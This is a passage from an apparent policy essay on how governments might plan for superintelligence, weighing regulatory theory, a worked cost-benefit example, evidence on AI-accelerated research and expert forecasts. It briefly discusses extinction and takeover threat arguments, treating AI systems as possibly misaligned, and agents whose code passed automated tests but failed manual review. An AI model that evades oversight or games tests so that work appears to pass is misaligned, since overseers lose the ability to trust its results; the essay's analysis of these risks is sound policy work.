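The dilemma is also less severe than it sounds. Legal scholar Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks*, written before ChatGPT, reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that rich democracies have managed three types of risk well. The first comes from new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways, such as a new engine that emits known pollutants. The second is risk that experts can't calculate well but can guard against with several layers of protection, as with nuclear power and airliners. The third is risk from scientific research itself, where public funders can halt work while experts examine the danger, as they did with early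 genetic engineering.

AI fits Parson's list of difficult cases better. He calls it a weakly defined technology because the term covers many different capabilities, so a rule aimed at "AI" will catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. The amount of harm it does also depends heavily on how people choose to use it. Parson says regulation usually lags behind a technology and then catches up, as it did with polluting cars, but he adds that this works only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. People who fear superintelligence think there would be no time to catch up.

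### Keeping options open

Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling explain that he called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost", and advised choosing options with low fixed costs when nobody can know the control cost in advance. For example, a government that hires thirty AI specialists can move them to other work if the danger fails to appear, but it will find it much harder to change course if it creates a secret national laboratory with its own budget and supporters in the legislature.

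He also described a trap for planners that he called the "hedging circle". To be safe, energy planners forecast high growth in demand and built large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, demand grew, and the forecast looked correct. Meanwhile, energy efficiency and smaller, scattered power sources appeared riskier than they were. Treating superintelligence as a prize or a race could start a similar circle. A government that expects enormous demand for computing power approves the data centres, companies find uses for them, and officials take the growth as proof that they were right.

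Rules can also become hard to change. In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations calls for urgent action because rules take years while AI changes in months. But it also warns that the EU's AI Act may be premature, may lock institutions into a course that doesn't fit how AI develops, and will be hard to amend. Amending the act proved easier than the Centre warned. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the EU did so in about nine months, postponing some duties and adding a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. But the core obligations didn't change, so the amendment is weak evidence that a government could abandon a mistaken approach altogether.

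Parson recommends that governments facing deep uncertainty accept stricter early controls than the evidence fully supports, provided regulators can later tighten, loosen or redraw them. This would give technical bodies more power, which Parson admits raises questions of democratic legitimacy. The critics' worry about who counts as an expert also applies here.

Waiting does not always keep options open either. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, no government can recall it.

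### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 50, and early action costs 1 and would prevent a fifth of that loss, saving 10. Let p be the probability that the premise is right, meaning that the catastrophe is coming. If the premise is wrong, the government has spent 1 for nothing and has also made its other policies worse, perhaps by blocking useful products or taking inspectors away from fraud. Call this extra harm the distortion cost, D.

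The expected benefit of acting is 10p, and the expected cost is 1 + (1 − p)D. Acting pays when

10p > 1 + (1 − p)D, which is the same as p > (1 + D) / (10 + D).

This compares acting now with never acting, but a government can also wait. Suppose waiting would reveal for certain whether the premise is right, but late action would save only 5. Waiting is then worth 4p, because the government pays 1 to save 5 if the premise is right and does nothing if it is wrong. Acting now beats waiting when p > (1 + D) / (6 + D).

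| Distortion cost D | p needed for acting now to beat never acting | p needed for acting now to beat waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The harm done by a mistaken plan (D) matters as much as the probability of superintelligence (p). Two ministers who both put p at 0.3 should still disagree about whether to act if one thinks D is 2 and the other thinks it is 10. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that drastic measures would leave society less able to cope is about D, so a better forecast of superintelligence would not refute it. Following Collingridge's advice would lower D. If a review clause let the government undo a bad plan after a fifth of the damage, D would fall from 10 to 2, and the probability needed to justify acting would fall from 0.55 to 0.25.

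Which column applies depends on how long the institutions take to build. If they take so long that acting late would save nothing, waiting has no value and the first column applies. If acting late would work nearly as well as acting early, there is little reason to hurry.

The share of the loss that early action would prevent is as much a guess as the probability. If it were only a tenth, a government with D at 2 would need p above 0.43 for acting early to be better than doing nothing. A warning that superintelligence is dangerous supports a rule only if the rule would make superintelligence safer.

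### Invented probabilities and enormous losses

Nobody can estimate p by counting past cases, because there are none. *The Problem* (Bensinger, Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2025) quotes two estimates from Geoffrey Hinton. He would tell governments there is a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, but in April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. With D at 2, a minister would act if they took the second figure for p, but not if they took the first.

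The usual defence is right that a government can't avoid the bet by refusing to estimate p, since doing nothing is also right only for some values of p. The calculation needs only a judgement about whether p is above or below a threshold. For the same reason, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to labelling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority. But if an honest range for p runs from 0.05 to 0.6, it includes every threshold in the first column of the table. The government then can't justify a measure that would do great harm if the premise were wrong, and it should look first for measures with a small D.

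Enormous losses cause a different problem. If the loss from the catastrophe rises from 50 to 50,000 and there is no distortion, acting is worthwhile whenever p exceeds one in ten thousand. If the loss is large enough, any frightening story seems to justify any policy.

The calculation is flawed because it lets the loss grow while D, the harm done by the remedy, stays small. A permanent world dictatorship set up to prevent superintelligence would itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, since humanity would permanently lose its prospects. If D also rises to 10,000, the threshold returns to about one half. High stakes are therefore a reason to act only if the remedy could not be comparably bad, which is easier to believe of an audit than of worldwide surveillance.

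Governments have dealt with tiny chances of total ruin before. A few physicists once suggested that new particle colliders might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Experts assessed the claim while the colliders were being built, judged the risk acceptable, and let the experiments go ahead. Parson tentatively counts this as a success but concedes that, given how little was known, people may just have been lucky.

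Many people who warn about superintelligence do not base their case on a tiny chance of catastrophe. Bensinger and colleagues, who include researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. If they are right, the case for planning ahead does not require multiplying a small probability by a huge loss, so the serious dispute is over whether their estimate is anywhere near correct.

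### Measures that both camps accept

Some measures would be worth taking under very different forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes AI automating AI research and quickly becoming superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published the same month, does not predict this. In July 2025, members of both teams met at a workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. They then worked with the researcher Nicholas Carlini to write a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

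Both teams agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, and that society should not depend on alignment as its only defence. They would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and would not let current systems control data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions on their own. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. They also want governments to employ people who can follow the technology and evaluate models. Both teams think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and that very rapid advances made in secret by a company would be dangerous.

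D is close to zero for these measures because most of them would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. An auditor who finds no sign of a runaway system may still find a serious security flaw. D is not exactly zero, since auditors cost money and small firms find paperwork harder to afford than large ones do. Some of the article's forecasts now look wrong. Both teams expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but in 2026 AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This error doesn't undermine the recommendations, which didn't depend on the forecast.

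The list leaves out pauses, licences and limits on downloadable models, the measures most likely to do harm if the premise is wrong. The two teams' forecasts lead to different policies on these measures. Kokotajlo's team also expects other means of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it considers solving alignment essential, while Narayanan and Kapoor consider it helpful.

In the Asterisk article, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would have failed or stopped being useful if AI able to match top people at virtually everything were built and widely used within a decade. In a passage the article quotes, they also say that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. A government that prefers their view therefore knows which developments to watch for and has a reason to fund people who can monitor them.

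### Direction, speed and scale

Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics but argues that they have to plan for the possibility that they are wrong. In November 2026 he separated the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each claim is about the direction of change as well as its speed and scale. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that the changes will be slower, more uneven or less extreme than enthusiasts expect, not that AI is heading in a different direction.

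Williams also thinks that none of these arguments is decisive, so collective decisions should allow for the possibility that the enthusiasts are right about speed as well. He notes that sceptical forecasts have failed too. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. He weighs this against a general presumption that extraordinary events are rare and that anyone who predicts the fastest transformation in history needs very strong evidence.

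The distinction between the direction and speed of AI progress is useful because only some plans depend on dates. If a government trains model inspectors in 2027 and the dangerous systems arrive in 2035, the inspectors will have had eight years of practice. A six-month pause in 2027 would have achieved little by then. Someone who is confident about the direction but unsure of the speed should favour measures that keep their value, and should want any date-specific measure to require little sacrifice.

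However, being right about direction is a low standard. I. J. Good was right about it in 1965 but got the date wrong. If a forecast is wrong about scale, planners may also need a different plan, not just a later one. If AI becomes superhuman at finding software flaws but remains mediocre at managing people, the urgent work is securing hospitals and banks, and a treaty against superintelligence would do little to protect them.

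### The case for plain warnings

Campaigners who fear extinction from superintelligence could talk to officials about deepfakes or terrorism instead. Officials may find those topics easier to discuss, and the resulting rules might help a little with superintelligence too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for halting the race to build superintelligence, reject this strategy. Soares gives four reasons on behalf of them both in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*

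There are four reasons for campaigners worried about superintelligence to raise it directly with officials. The first is honesty, since people tend to notice something slightly wrong when a speaker argues about an issue he considers secondary. The second is that officials are more receptive to the subject than campaigners fear. At one dinner, after guests had cautiously raised AI-assisted terrorism, an elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI that could kill everyone and might exist within three years. The third is that rules for deepfakes or bioterrorism won't stop anyone from building superintelligence. The fourth is that there may not be time to lead people gradually from familiar risks to the larger one.

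The third reason is the strongest, and a critic of superintelligence framing can accept it. Legislators write a law to fit the reason they have been given. If campaigners who want to stop superintelligence promote a bill as protection against deepfakes, its definitions may suit neither purpose. Plain warnings about superintelligence also let officials examine the premise and reject it, which they can't do if nobody states it.

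The evidence that plain warnings work is weaker. Officials who have dinner with Soares are probably more interested in AI than most, and a receptive conversation may not lead to legislation. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (September 2026) recalled in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that the book had been an instant bestseller and that Representative Brad Sherman had held it up in Congress. Both suggest that the book drew attention, but neither shows that it changed policy.

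A sincere belief can still be false, and the speaker's confidence strongly affects what seems reasonable. In the worked example, someone who puts p at 0.95 should act even if a mistaken plan would do harm of up to 170, more than three times the harm of the catastrophe. Someone who puts p at 0.2 should accept harm of no more than 1.25. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore support measures that a less certain listener should refuse, even if the listener believes they are sincere.

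Such a listener can still take the warning seriously. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, endorsed the book even though he doubted that AI is on course to cause extinction. He acknowledged that his doubt might be a failure of imagination, and he still wanted prudent steps against the worst outcomes.

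## What tests of AI systems show about the limits of machine learning

A government's estimate of how likely superintelligence is should depend partly on the limits of machine learning. Sceptics have claimed that there are several such limits, and most of these claims can be tested because they predict particular results.

### What the sceptics predicted

Before the summer of 2025, some mathematicians dismissed AI models as too error-prone to be useful, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). If models can't reason reliably, they should rarely produce a correct proof, because a single false step invalidates it. METR's *Q* (2026), a study of how fast discoveries are being made, quotes a related complaint from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said in April 2025 that models had memorised nearly every known fact but "haven't, as far as I know, made a single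 new discovery". AI Now's claim that AI only remixes what people have made also implies that models won't make new discoveries.

Another objection concerns agents, AI models that carry out tasks using software tools. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time but never notices its mistakes will complete a 100-step task correctly only about 37% of the time. By this reasoning, AI should do well on short exam questions and badly on projects that take a person several days.

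In September 2026, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, made the broader objection that we "have no idea how to create" superintelligent machines, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He thinks that making language models larger will not be nearly enough and that many key technical innovations are missing. AI companies answer that their models will find these innovations by programming better versions of themselves, which Newport calls a "trope" that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. A growing number of AI researchers regard the language-model approach as a dead end, according to The Decoder. If they are right, progress should stall until somebody invents a different kind of system.

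Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about diffusion concerns how people and organisations adopt AI. It implies that productivity statistics will change slowly however capable AI becomes, so a mathematical breakthrough does not count against it.

### Proofs and discoveries

Quanta Magazine reports that AI's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 persuaded sceptical mathematicians to start experimenting with AI models. The score did not show that AI could do research, because Olympiad problems have known answers.

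In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's announcement that an internal version of its Astra model had produced new results on ten open problems, using about $2,000 of computation at the company's public prices. People then wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model translated them into a formal language. Formal proofs are a good test of the claim that models cannot reason, because the software that checks them accepts a proof only if every step follows.

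A list of successes doesn't show how often AI fails. OpenAI had also tried problems it could not solve, and Understanding AI, a newsletter, guessed that the company had succeeded on at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it attempted. The newsletter preferred to use FrontierMath's fixed set of 50 open problems. AI had solved three of them, mostly less interesting ones.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong contributor djbinder, also uses a fixed list, but a much more demanding one. It ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians resolved between 1992 and 2025, and the previous record for a whole year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which can be found by searching and can take less insight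 than a proof, made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Frequent mention is an imperfect measure of importance, and 68 of the 100 problems remain open. Even so, the claim that AI makes no discoveries is no longer defensible. Patel was describing the models of April 2025, and it would be a mistake to treat his description as a permanent limit. METR suggests that the change may have come from training. Earlier language models learned mainly from human-written text, while newer ones also learn by attempting problems and getting feedback on whether they succeeded. Newport's claim about scaling is therefore hard to test, because companies have been changing how they train language models as well as making them larger.

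Mathematics is not the only field where discovery has sped up. METR compared the rate of discoveries in several fields before and after January 2026, and found the sharpest change in reports of security flaws in software:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in all of 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18 |
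| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

AI gets credit for much of the increase in flaws found at cURL and OpenSSL, two programs that much internet software relies on, but for little of the increase at Firefox and Microsoft. Many of the new flaws are minor. In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used rose 10%. That gap may narrow, because attackers often exploit a flaw months after its disclosure.

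METR found no clear acceleration in efforts to make algorithms more efficient. Stockfish, a free chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, and language models have contributed almost nothing to those gains. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI has contributed five improvements, which account for a fairly small share of the progress. These results bear more directly on recursive self-improvement than a famous theorem does, because much of AI research consists of finding more efficient ways to train models.

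AI companies may be making such discoveries and keeping them secret. But Google DeepMind published one example in 2025, in which its AlphaEvolve system sped up an important calculation in the training of Gemini models by 23%. This reduced total training time by only 1%, because training involves much other work.

### Long tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure of task length behind METR's doubling times because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. But results on this measure depend on how success is judged. When METR (2025) gave an agent a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

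The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work by testing AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its result is judged at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent they tested scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high-effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

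In October 2025, agents failed at almost all freelance work. Thirteen months later, the best score was more than 16 times higher. That change is too large for a policy to depend on agents remaining bad at projects. But Fable 5.2 still fell short on nearly three projects in five, and a client who can't tell in advance which ones will go wrong has to check all of them.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents had completed, without human help, 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied a great deal by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

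Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, so the overall rate of 46% is hard to interpret. It overstates how much of AI research agents could do if researchers avoid tasks that agents usually fail. Researchers may also assign harder tasks as agents improve, in which case the rate would understate that improvement.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives more detail about what people still do. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Together, agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a person worked, but only a minimal fraction of what they wrote was high-level planning. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. The study also reports that attendance fell at sessions several teams held to help researchers fix their experiments, and that one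 team stopped holding them because agents had become good at this troubleshooting.

Demonstrations by AI companies can make agents look more independent than they are. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In a follow-up to their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noted that the prompt was thousands of lines long. They also noted that Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code, although operating systems of this kind are common student projects. They still concluded that the demonstration added to the evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. The simple calculation about compounding errors does not hold for such tasks because agents can notice and correct some of their own mistakes.

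### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Newport's dismissal of recursive self-improvement is the sceptical claim that matters most for superintelligence. If language models can speed up research enough, they might help people find whatever innovations are missing, and the inadequacy of today's models would matter much less.

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Over eleven weeks, a small METR team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

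That figure comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

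METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. It found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this might change soon.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders, including legislators, therefore can't check METR's reasoning on the central question and have to trust its judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed the redactions, which counts in its favour. AP (2026) also simplified the finding, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier but leaving out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

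The 80% figure is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

If AI doubles the amount of research labour, progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast with the same computing power, and twice as fast if computing power also doubles. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would want to run more experiments, so part of the speed-up should be attributed to the additional computing power. By this accounting, AI's share is less than half. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as an explanation, but experiments are a separate use. If experiments contribute this much, regulators could effectively slow progress by limiting computing power for research.

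According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's index of model capability had risen steadily, apart from an unusually high score for Gemini 4 Argon, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

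Both findings could be true. Anthropic may have better research agents or may use them more, and the two companies used different indexes. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers would also fit a large speed-up at one company and little at another. But DeepMind's position may be changing. In an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. That is hard to reconcile with the October report unless the effect was recent or he was using a looser standard. A government should not assume that one company's figure describes the whole industry.

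The amount of code AI writes is a poor guide here, as the DeepMind report shows. METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI tools at work and separated gains in speed from gains in value. For example, a researcher might use AI to make twenty charts in the time it once took to make two, but if only three are worth having, the gain in value is much smaller than the gain in speed. OpenAI likewise expects its overall pace of progress to rise less than the amount of code and the number of experiments, because the work agents cannot do becomes the bottleneck.

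Faster research might lead people to conclude that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, and that an intelligence explosion will follow. Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) thinks the METR report strongly supports the first conclusion but only moderately supports the second. For an explosion to happen, better AI has to provide more research labour, that labour has to produce more progress, and this cycle has to keep accelerating even if computing power stays fixed.

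The need for experiments may limit how much AI can speed up AI research. Davidson notes that research at Anthropic sped up about twofold without running short of computing power, which is evidence against the economists who expected a shortage almost immediately. Computing power could still become a bottleneck later. Some improvements may also depend on methods that work only in very large models, so researchers would have to wait for more chips. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But a year is a short time to judge a process that might depend on new chip factories and power stations.

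The measurements may become less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on many of its benchmarks, and once a model gets nearly every question right, the benchmark cannot show whether the next model is slightly or vastly better.

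### Productivity and diffusion

Official economic statistics have changed far less than AI's abilities. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. The Knight First Amendment Institute essayists noted in their reply to Derek Thompson that US unemployment was below 5% in the spring, and that employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

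The economy as a whole grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). Some of that growth came from building data centres and other AI infrastructure. This spending counts towards output immediately, so it shows that companies expect AI to be valuable, not that AI has made workers such as accountants or nurses more productive.

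A very capable tool can have a small effect on productivity statistics. Suppose AI halves the time needed for tasks that take up a tenth of working hours. If people use the saved time equally productively, output per hour rises by about 5%. If firms take five years to adopt the tool, that is about 1% a year, which is valuable but hard to distinguish from other influences on productivity.

Unreliable agents slow adoption further. In a paper described by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors propose measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind accuracy. Two agents might each process 95% of insurance claims correctly, but one always fails on the same rare type of claim while the other fails unpredictably. An insurer can send the rare claims to a person and let the first agent handle the rest. With the second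 agent, the insurer has to check every claim, which removes much of the saving.

AI companies face fewer of these obstacles than most employers. Their staff know the tools well, can use them cheaply and often work on problems similar to those the tools were built for. OpenAI's use of agents is therefore a poor guide to how fast a hospital will adopt them, and a hospital's experience is little help in estimating how fast OpenAI's research can go.

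### Which limits still hold

Two of the sceptics' claims have failed, because AI makes new discoveries and can carry out long chains of reasoning, at least in mathematics, where software can check the steps. AI is still limited on long tasks, though much less than before, and people still do most of the planning in AI research. AI has so far spread slowly, as predicted. Newport's claim that superintelligence needs many more innovations is still open, partly because he does not say which innovations or how long they would take. Almost any result short of superintelligence is therefore consistent with it.

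The failed claims were arguments against expecting superintelligence soon, but their failure doesn't establish that it is near. The most impressive results come from mathematics and software security, where answers are relatively easy to check. Superintelligence would also have to outdo the best people at tasks where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one, such as choosing a research programme or running a negotiation.

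The remaining limits do not rule it out either. An AI company could automate its research while most law firms were still learning to use older models, because only the company's own researchers would need to adopt the new ones. Productivity statistics average over the entire economy and come out after the quarter ends, so they could look ordinary until very late in that process. A government that wants early warning would learn more from tracking how often agents plan research successfully and whether they begin to make important contributions to model training without human help.

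## Forecasts and surveys of experts

Tests show what AI can do now, but planners also need some idea of when much more capable systems might arrive. Since 2022, most forecasters have expected AI's abilities to improve more slowly than they did. Most also expected AI to have little effect on jobs and economic output by now, and they were right. These results give little guidance on whose forecasts to trust for dates decades away.

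### The 2025 survey of researchers

In March 2025, Eryk Salvaggio argued in Tech Policy Press that policymakers were acting on AI companies' promises of AGI even though most scientists doubted those promises. His main evidence was a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI 2025), a society of AI researchers. The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Academia was the main affiliation for 67% and corporate research for 19%, and just over half were in North America. Of the respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

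The first figure measures opinion about a method, but Salvaggio used it as evidence about timing. Someone who thinks scaling alone will fail can still expect AGI soon if they expect researchers to find the missing methods quickly. Companies have changed how they train models since the survey, so nobody can now say whether the 76% were right about the approaches of early 2025. The second figure measures support for an acceptable balance of risks, which isn't a forecast. A researcher who expected AGI within a year might want such a balance especially strongly.

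"Unlikely" is also a vague word to plan by. A researcher who uses it might mean a 20% chance, which in the earlier example was enough to justify early action if a mistaken plan did no further harm.

Respondents chose which of the report's 17 topics to answer questions about, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, for example, and 31% chose robots and other AI with bodies. Most respondents were academics, and according to AAAI's report, leading models cost too much for universities to develop. Academics therefore had less to gain from getting investors excited, but they also saw less of what the companies were building.

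Salvaggio was still right that it was misleading to tell ministers in 2025 that scientists agreed AGI was close. But the AAAI report did not dismiss the subject. Its chapter on ethics and safety described some ideas about AI's future as "no longer being futuristic" because of recent advances.

### How quickly the answers date

Researchers have answered similar questions about human-level AI for a decade, so their answers can be compared over time. For a few years the answers hardly changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds of human-level AI by 2058, and that a new group surveyed in 2019 said 2060. But people who answered both surveys moved their date from 2062 to 2076. Sceptics complain of this pattern, in which the expected date moved back fourteen years in only three.

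AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) put nearly the same questions to 2,778 researchers in October 2023. It found that the expected time to human-level performance had fallen by one to five decades since the previous survey, fourteen months earlier.

The drop covers a wide range partly because the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Researchers gave very different dates for "high level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor", although the two sound alike. The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. An analyst has to fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement.

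A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers became outdated even faster. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey.

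Researchers' opinions about policy may be changing too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier models. The survey's question differed from AAAI's, so comparing the two results can't show whether researchers changed their minds. But a government that relied only on such polls could have found reasons to ignore AGI in March 2025 and to slow the whole industry in November 2026.

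### Forecasting tournaments

Unlike surveys, forecasting tournaments reward participants for being right. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on questions about world events. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

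By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 7.2% | 25% |
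| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the generalists more than the specialists. The four results are closer to one surprise than to four, because improvements in the same language models contributed to all of them. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to cost much less in 2024 than it did, and superforecasters expected machines to capture about 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

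Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But as individuals they failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still did not beat extending the trend. A ministry should therefore extend the current trend before paying for expert opinion, and should then ask many experts rather than one.

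The institute later set up a standing panel called LEAP, which includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd, who joined in August 2025, compared its forecasts with events. He had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so a finding that others were too cautious favours his earlier view, but he also reports forecasts he got wrong. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. Most panellists expected a lower score, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

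The errors were smaller for questions about the economy than for questions about laboratory results. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most correctly expected no large effect yet on employment or economic output. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between invention and diffusion, although adoption was also somewhat faster than forecast.

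### Revised timelines

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes its forecasts and revises them every few months. Its record is unusually easy to follow if readers distinguish between the several milestones it forecasts.

When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Many readers missed the difference, and in November 2025 the group added a note to explain it. The most likely year can be well before the median when a forecaster also thinks there is a fair chance of a long delay.

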